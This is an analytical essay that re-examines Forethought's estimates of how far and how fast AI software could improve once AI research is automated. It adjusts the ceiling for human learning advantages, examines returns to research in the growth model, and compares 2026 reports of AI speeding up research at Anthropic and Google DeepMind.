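Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that continual learning is essential. They base this on what they call the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is far more complex than any learner or simulator. They reason that a learner's picture of the world can therefore only be approximate and needs constant updating.

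A small example shows why updating could beat any amount of prior training. Suppose a quantity is +1 for a month, then −1 for a month, and keeps switching at irregular intervals. A forecaster that must always give the same prediction does best by predicting 0, and is always wrong by 1 no matter how much past data it has. A forecaster that updates its prediction after each observation is right except just after a switch.

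But a fixed network can also solve this problem if its context includes recent observations, because it can learn the rule "predict the last value". It needs new parameters only when the required adjustment is too large or too subtle to make from context. The board-game results suggest that models can make more adjustments from context than they could a few months earlier.

A retrained model can also be trained on a full record of what a continual learner experienced, in mixed order, which avoids the interference that comes from learning one thing after another. In Dohare and colleagues' experiment with 100 kinds of objects, the network that started afresh did better than the one that kept learning, despite losing its earlier training. Restarting also allows a company to change the network's design, and it removes early mistakes that a continual learner might keep building on.

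Sutton says in the podcast that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. If he is right, a system that never stops learning could avoid some of these disadvantages. However, the 2024 experiments with that algorithm mainly tested whether a network could keep learning new tasks, so they are weaker evidence about whether it could remember old ones.

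A record may also be an imperfect substitute for the experience, because it contains the results of actions the earlier system chose, and a better system would have tried different ones. But a retrained model can act for itself, so it can get by with some new experience without having to repeat the whole history.

The case for a higher ceiling is strongest for work that depends on information too local, private or short-lived to reach a training run. A system that helps one hospital ward might need to learn the habits of its staff faster than any company could retrain it. If notes and small updates can't capture those habits, retraining won't make up for the delay, however much computation it uses.

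AI research has much less of this problem because its experiments leave digital records that any later model can study. Copies of an AI that have learned different things can also pool their records for the next training run, which people can't do with their memories. Until copies can merge what they have learned more directly, part of Forethought's gain from better coordination would arrive only with each new model. For AI research, the lasting offset from lacking human-style continual learning is probably close to zero, but the delay could range from a few weeks to more than a year.

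## How the totals change when human advantages are counted

Davidson and Houlden estimate the room for improvement above the human level at 4 to 14 OOMs, before cutting the upper end to 10. The table recalculates their total using ranges that a sceptic, someone in the middle and a proponent might choose after weighing inheritance, exploration, teaching and lifelong learning. The revised figures are only illustrative.

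| Listed gain (in OOMs) | Original | Sceptic | Middle | Proponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data than a lifetime supplies | 1–5 | 0–2 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| More of the data relevant | 0.5–1 | 0–0.5 | 0.3–1 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better data | 0.5–2.5 | 0–1.5 | 0.3–1.8 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 |
| Going beyond the best human variation | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
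| Better learning algorithms | 0.5–1.5 | 0–1 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Better coordination | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
| **Sum** | **4–14** | **1.4–9** | **3.5–12** | **4–16** |

A factor of 3 is slightly less than half an OOM, which is why the sceptic's low end comes to 1.4 and not 1.5.

### Why the rows change

The data row changes most, because the brain's inherited structure makes up for some of its apparent shortage of data. Recalculating with the Chinchilla formula gave a gain of 4.7 OOMs without any inheritance. If AI cannot copy whatever makes human observations more valuable, the gain falls to 2 OOMs when each is worth about 30 of the AI's, and to zero when each is worth about 400. The sceptic's range covers those cases. The middle range runs from 1.1 OOMs, if the inheritance is worth a factor of 100 and AI has to do without it, to 3.9 OOMs, if it is worth a factor of ten and AI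 can copy it without extra resources. A proponent can leave the row unchanged by arguing that most of the inheritance is a fixed head start, which hardly matters in a large training run.

For relevance, the sceptic counts only the factor of 3 from studying around the clock. The sceptic allows nothing for skipping poetry or childhood play, because an expert may need that general experience, and at the low end assumes that even the extra hours go on replay and practice. The middle view sets aside eight hours a day for replay, which lowers the bottom of the range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2. The proponent argues that five years of study at eight hours a day use only about a twentieth of the baseline, so a factor of 30 is plausible for someone who learned the subject quickly.

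The estimated gain from better data shrinks because human experts already learn from selected material. The sceptic's upper value is the 30-fold gain that remains if this material is already ten times as good as unselected experience. The middle view supposes that it is three times as good and that a third of each run's computation goes into making new material, which leaves a gain of about 67-fold. The sceptic's lower value is zero because AI would need lessons beyond human knowledge, and spending two-thirds of the computation on making them would cancel a threefold gain.

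The row for better algorithms depends on how thoroughly evolution searched. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that evolution explored circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar solutions in distant lineages, and that human researchers then rediscovered the same ones. If so, a design many OOMs better would have to be in a rare, isolated region that both searches missed. The essay argues against an AI takeoff within hours or days, so it is weaker evidence about what a year of automated research could find. The sceptic's low end also reflects lifelong learning, where a better algorithm might need its whole advantage just to match the brain.

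The middle view leaves that row unchanged. The best models explored the ARC-AGI-3 games about as efficiently as people, and notes and retraining can replace much of continual learning, so neither advantage clearly lowers the ceiling. The proponent's factor of 1,000 is arbitrary, but Davidson accepted a much wider range for this item, and evolution worked under limits on genome size, food and time that AI researchers don't share.

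Human advantages have little effect on the other three rows. The gain from human variation comes from comparing people with each other, and they all have the same kinds of advantage. AI copies that cannot merge what they have learned can still pool their records for the next training run, so they lose time more than ability. Evolution fitted the brain's inherited structure to its hardware, and a harsher sceptic might lower the estimate for physical constraints for that reason, but Davidson and Houlden mention this drawback and presumably allowed for it in the low end of their range.

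### Whether the cut to 10 already allows for this

Cutting the upper end from 14 to 10 OOMs brings the published range close to the middle view. The range now centres on 7 OOMs, and the midpoints of the middle view's seven rows add up to about 8. The new upper end is also close to the sceptic's, which is 9. But the low end stayed at 4, while the sceptic's is 1.4, so the published range excludes the cases in which human advantages matter most.

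Davidson and Houlden also made the cut because of overlap between the gains and because the original upper end of 14 seemed extreme to them. A smaller set of gains can still overlap. Taking the same share, two-sevenths, off the revised upper ends lowers the sceptic's from 9 to 6.4 and the middle one from 12 to about 9. This may be too large a cut for the sceptic, because part of the original cut was made only because 14 seemed so high.

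The next table applies that proportional cut to the gains of the sceptic and the middle view, leaves the proponent's gains unchanged, and adds the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning.

| View | Above the human level | Total from ASARA | Midpoint | Share of the range beyond 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1.4–6.4 | 3.4–12.4 | 8 | 27% |
| Middle | 3.5–9 | 5.5–15 | 10 | about half |
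| Published | 4–10 | 6–16 | 11 | 60% |
| Proponent | 4–16 | 6–22 | 14 | 75% |

Without the extra cut, the sceptic's total is 3.4 to 15, with a midpoint of about 9.

Human advantages do not also justify reducing the gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) between AI and the human level. Under the offset rule, only an AI weakness that no software can fix reduces the total, and it is subtracted only once. A sceptic who has already lowered the gain from data because AI lacks the brain's inheritance cannot subtract that inheritance from the gap too.

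The gap could also be smaller because chips may be poorly suited to the brain's kind of computation. *Contra Yudkowsky* estimates that the brain performs about 1e14 sparse synaptic operations per second (only a few connections are active at a time), equivalent to perhaps 1e16 ordinary FLOP per second. A high-end graphics processor performs about 1e15 FLOP per second but only about 1e12 memory operations, so fetching data may limit its speed. The essay therefore estimates that matching a human lifetime of learning on such processors would take 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP. With ASARA at 1e28 FLOP, the gap would be 2 to 4 OOMs. The sceptic's total would then be 3.4 to 10.4 OOMs, with a midpoint of 7.

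The compute used to train ASARA matters just as much. If better methods let AI companies train ASARA with 1e27 FLOP, the gap shrinks by 1 OOM because the companies will already have made that part of the progress.

### The growth model and returns to research

How a lower total changes the forecast depends on how software improves in Forethought's simulation. The central quantity is r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough AI labour to make the next one arrive sooner. If r is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the added labour can make up for, and progress slows.

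*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), an earlier Forethought paper, compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. Davidson and Houlden start from one such comparison and adjust it.

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
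| Efficiency gains can also make models more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Hardware stays at one scale, where past progress was slower (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Software has used up some of its room by 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimate has a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Several steps behind it are judgements, including the doubling for capability, for which the evidence ranged from about 1.7 to 2.5.

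The value of r sets whether progress speeds up, and another parameter, p, helps to set how quickly. It measures how much the pace of research rises when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles, and its median is 0.3. Each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by

2^(p(1 − 1/r)).

If r is 2.5, the pace of progress doubles after five or six doublings of software. At the median r of 1.2, it would take twenty doublings, so the acceleration is weak from the start.

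It also fades. Forethought lowers r by the same amount for every doubling of software, until it reaches zero at the effective limit. If the limit is D OOMs away and software has advanced by x OOMs, then

r(x) = r × (1 − x/D).

Acceleration ends when r(x) falls to 1, which happens at

x = D(1 − 1/r).

With the published medians, D = 11 and r = 1.2, progress accelerates for 1.8 OOMs, and its pace peaks at only about 1.3 times the level when the company deployed ASARA. Progress then continues for another 9 OOMs but keeps slowing. If r were 2.4, acceleration would last for 6.4 OOMs. Progress never accelerates if r is below 1, however far away the limit is.

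The straight line is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns might worsen much earlier, perhaps because large gains need experiments that the company cannot afford, or might hold up until software is within 1 OOM of the limit. If returns hold up that long, the limit would matter far more, because software would improve at an accelerating pace for nearly the whole distance to it.

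### How the distance to the limit also sets r

The last step in the table, from 1.7 to 1.2, depends on the ceiling too. Davidson and Houlden expected software to advance by about 3 OOMs by 2030. With a limit about 10 OOMs away, r loses 0.17 for each OOM, or 0.51 in all. For any distance D, the same arithmetic gives

r = 1.7(1 − 3/D).

This is 1.19 at 10 OOMs and falls below 1 if D is less than about 7.3. A lower ceiling therefore shortens an explosion by leaving less room for improvement and by making progress less likely to accelerate.

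The paper is unclear about where the 10 OOMs begin. The arithmetic makes sense if they begin with the software of 2025, when the paper appeared, but then only 7 would remain at ASARA, well below the paper's median of 11. The text also points to the section that estimates the distance from ASARA. If the 10 OOMs begin at ASARA, the distance from 2025 is 13, and r should have fallen only to 1.31. An appendix supports measuring from 2025, because a variant of the simulation that starts "today" adds 3 OOMs to the distance and uses a median of 14.

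The next table applies both readings to the midpoints of the four views. For the reading from 2025, it adds 3 OOMs to the distance left at ASARA before using the formula.

| View | OOMs left at ASARA | r, if D starts in 2025 | OOMs of acceleration | r, if D starts at ASARA | OOMs of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 8 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 10 | 1.31 | 2.4 | 1.19 | 1.6 |
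| Published | 11 | 1.34 | 2.8 | 1.24 | 2.1 |
| Proponent | 14 | 1.40 | 4.0 | 1.34 | 3.5 |

If the distance D is measured from 2025, r drops below 1 only when fewer than about 4.3 OOMs remain at ASARA, which is near the bottom of the sceptic's range. If D is measured from ASARA, the threshold rises to 7.3 OOMs, and the sceptic's estimate is already below that if the sceptic also accepts the smaller gap to human learning. Measuring from 2025 is more consistent, because the 3 OOMs of progress before ASARA cannot be subtracted from a distance that starts at ASARA.

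### How sensitive the forecast is

Davidson tested the effect of raising the upper limit on gains beyond the brain from 10 to 16 OOMs. The result suggests that this limit has little effect on the milder forecast of three years' progress in one year.

The reason is that software progress speeds up when the company deploys ASARA. Forethought's simulation multiplies the pace by between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden based these figures on several estimates, including a survey of five AI researchers (10 times when asked directly, 28 times when asked about each source of speed separately) and a simple economic model (15 times). They chose lower figures than these estimates because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

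Software accounts for half of recent progress in the model, so software progress at six times the old pace gives three years of overall progress in one year, even without further acceleration. About 60% of the draws have an initial speed-up of at least 6. Ten years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of 20, which 17% of the draws reach. In the simulation, 57% of runs achieve three years of progress in one year and 18% achieve ten. These results are close to the steady-pace figures partly by luck, because progress accelerates in some runs, slows in others, and is cut short by the ceiling in some. The results differ more over four months, when a steady pace would give three years of progress in 21% of cases, compared with 41% in the simulation.

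The simulation draws r and D independently, so one run may combine a nearby limit with very high returns and another a distant limit with poor returns. Yet the paper used the distance to set r. Davidson and Houlden defend drawing r and p separately on the grounds that their best evidence is about r, but they do not discuss drawing r and D separately. Linking r and D would put more runs at both extremes. Davidson also kept the same range for r when testing a higher ceiling, so the test probably understates how much the ceiling matters.

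The following calculation uses the model's equations but does not appear in the paper. It estimates the size of the effect by following each view's midpoint for one year after ASARA, with the initial speed-up held at 8 and p at 0.3. In Forethought's model, software doubled every three months before ASARA, so a year of overall progress corresponds to eight doublings.

| View | OOMs left at ASARA | Years of progress, r fixed at 1.2 | r linked, D from 2025 | r linked, D from ASARA |
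|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Middle | 10 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Published | 11 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Proponent | 14 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

With r fixed, going from the sceptic's midpoint to the proponent's adds only one year of progress, in line with Davidson's test. With the link, it adds about three and a half years. The sceptic's midpoint still gives about three years of progress in one year. With r fixed at 1.2, the first year would bring less progress than that only if the limit were less than about 5 OOMs away.

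None of the midpoints comes near ten years of progress in one year. That outcome depends on draws with a high initial speed-up or high returns, and also on a limit more than 10 OOMs away. Limits that distant make up 60% of the published range but only 27% of the sceptic's. Human advantages therefore mainly affect the extreme scenarios. If they reduce the distance as much as the sceptic supposes, the published 20% probability of ten years of progress in one is too high, but estimating by how much would require a new simulation with r and D linked.

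The closest published test of changing r and the distance together is Forethought's gradual-boost variant, which starts before ASARA and lets AI speed up research gradually over five years. It uses a median r of 1.7 and a median distance of 14 OOMs. Compared with the matching run without the gradual start, the chance of three years' progress in one year rose from 56% to 59%, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to the more aggressive values. Davidson explained on LessWrong that a gradual start with unchanged values makes the explosion slower, because companies use up easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

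The retraining variant changed the results by only a couple of percentage points. Growth in computing power, which the simulation leaves out, would make an explosion faster but not much longer. Davidson guessed in the same discussion that it might make the later stages two or three times faster. But once r is below 1, progress slows so quickly that the added computing power might raise the progress made in one year from 10 years' worth to 11.

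### Where published positions fall

Some sceptics expect an explosion to end long before software efficiency nears its ceiling. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, 2025) argues that software research needs experiments as well as ideas. On fixed hardware, AI can supply any number of ideas but not the computing power to test them.

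How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Forethought sets it to 1. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They conclude that an explosion would then end after less than one order of magnitude of improvement.

Lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.7 greatly reduces how much extra labour helps. Suppose labour and computing power carry equal weight and a company multiplies its research labour by 900, as in the definition of ASARA, without buying more chips. With an elasticity of 1, the combined research input rises 30-fold, and more labour would raise it further. With an elasticity of 0.7, it rises 4.5-fold, and no amount of labour could raise it more than about 5-fold.

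Erdil and Barnett's argument is about a bottleneck and gives no estimate of the ceiling, so it does not fit any column of the revised table. The limit could be 16 OOMs away and research would still progress slowly towards it until the company bought more hardware. Someone who accepts this argument has little need to settle the dispute over human advantages, because even the sceptic's low end of 3.4 OOMs is more than such an explosion would use. As support, they note that experimental computing power and software efficiency had both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that one depends on the other. They also admit that their evidence is of low quality and that AI research might be an exception.

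*Contra Yudkowsky* implies a total at or below the sceptic's. It compares AI software with video games, where programmers needed only a few years to get nearly everything out of each new generation of hardware. Nobody is likely to get a modern game engine running on a 1970s Atari console. If AI software is similar, a company with a fixed set of chips would soon reach nearly the best performance they allow. But game programmers usually knew what they wanted the machine to display, whereas nobody knows how far today's methods are from the best possible learning algorithm.

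One forecaster gives about even odds that a software-only explosion could raise effective compute more than 500-fold (2.7 OOMs) above trend. All four midpoints are high enough to allow that, so this uncertainty is mainly about returns to research. The LessWrong readers who thought the paper's upper ends were too low belong in the proponent's column, and some would give even higher estimates. The critic asked why better algorithms shouldn't be worth a 3-million-fold gain. Using that figure would add 5 OOMs to the original upper end from the algorithms row alone.

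Davidson told critics that even if r starts above 1, there is a good chance it will fall below 1 within 10 OOMs of progress. In his model, r is certain to do so if the limit is at the median distance of 11 OOMs. Even if r starts at 3.6, the top of his range, acceleration would end after about 8 OOMs.

### What the 2026 speed-up reports can show

In an 11-week study reported in late 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether AI was accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration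 to AI assistance.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

If hardware supplied half of earlier progress and kept contributing at the same rate, the reported doubling of the overall pace means that software progress tripled. The gradual-boost variant's median path put software progress at roughly two to three times its old pace by then, so the report fits Forethought's assumptions about speed reasonably well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI improving its successors) says that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. The faster pace reported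 weakens one of Erdil and Barnett's arguments, that partial automation of research had so far produced no dramatic acceleration.

It does not refute their main argument, because Anthropic's hardware was not fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

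(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. A software explosion would produce only the part of the acceleration that comes from labour.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both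 statements could be true, because if improvements are getting harder to find, a lab may need AI's help just to keep up its old pace.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the Anthropic figures to make a "naive extrapolation" to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In Forethought's model, it compounds only while r is above 1, and only weakly when r is near 1.2. A doubled pace before full automation does not show how long the compounding will last.

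These reports also don't show how far away the limit is, because early progress looks almost the same whether the limit is near or distant. If r is 1.5 today, the straight-line rule would lower it after 1 OOM of progress on fixed hardware to 1.31 if the limit were 8 OOMs away and to 1.39 if it were 14. Researchers would have to measure r to within a few per cent to tell these apart, but METR's range for the speed-up alone runs from 1.1 to 2.9. Better evidence would come from training models with the same amount of computation each year and comparing their gains in capability with the research effort behind them.
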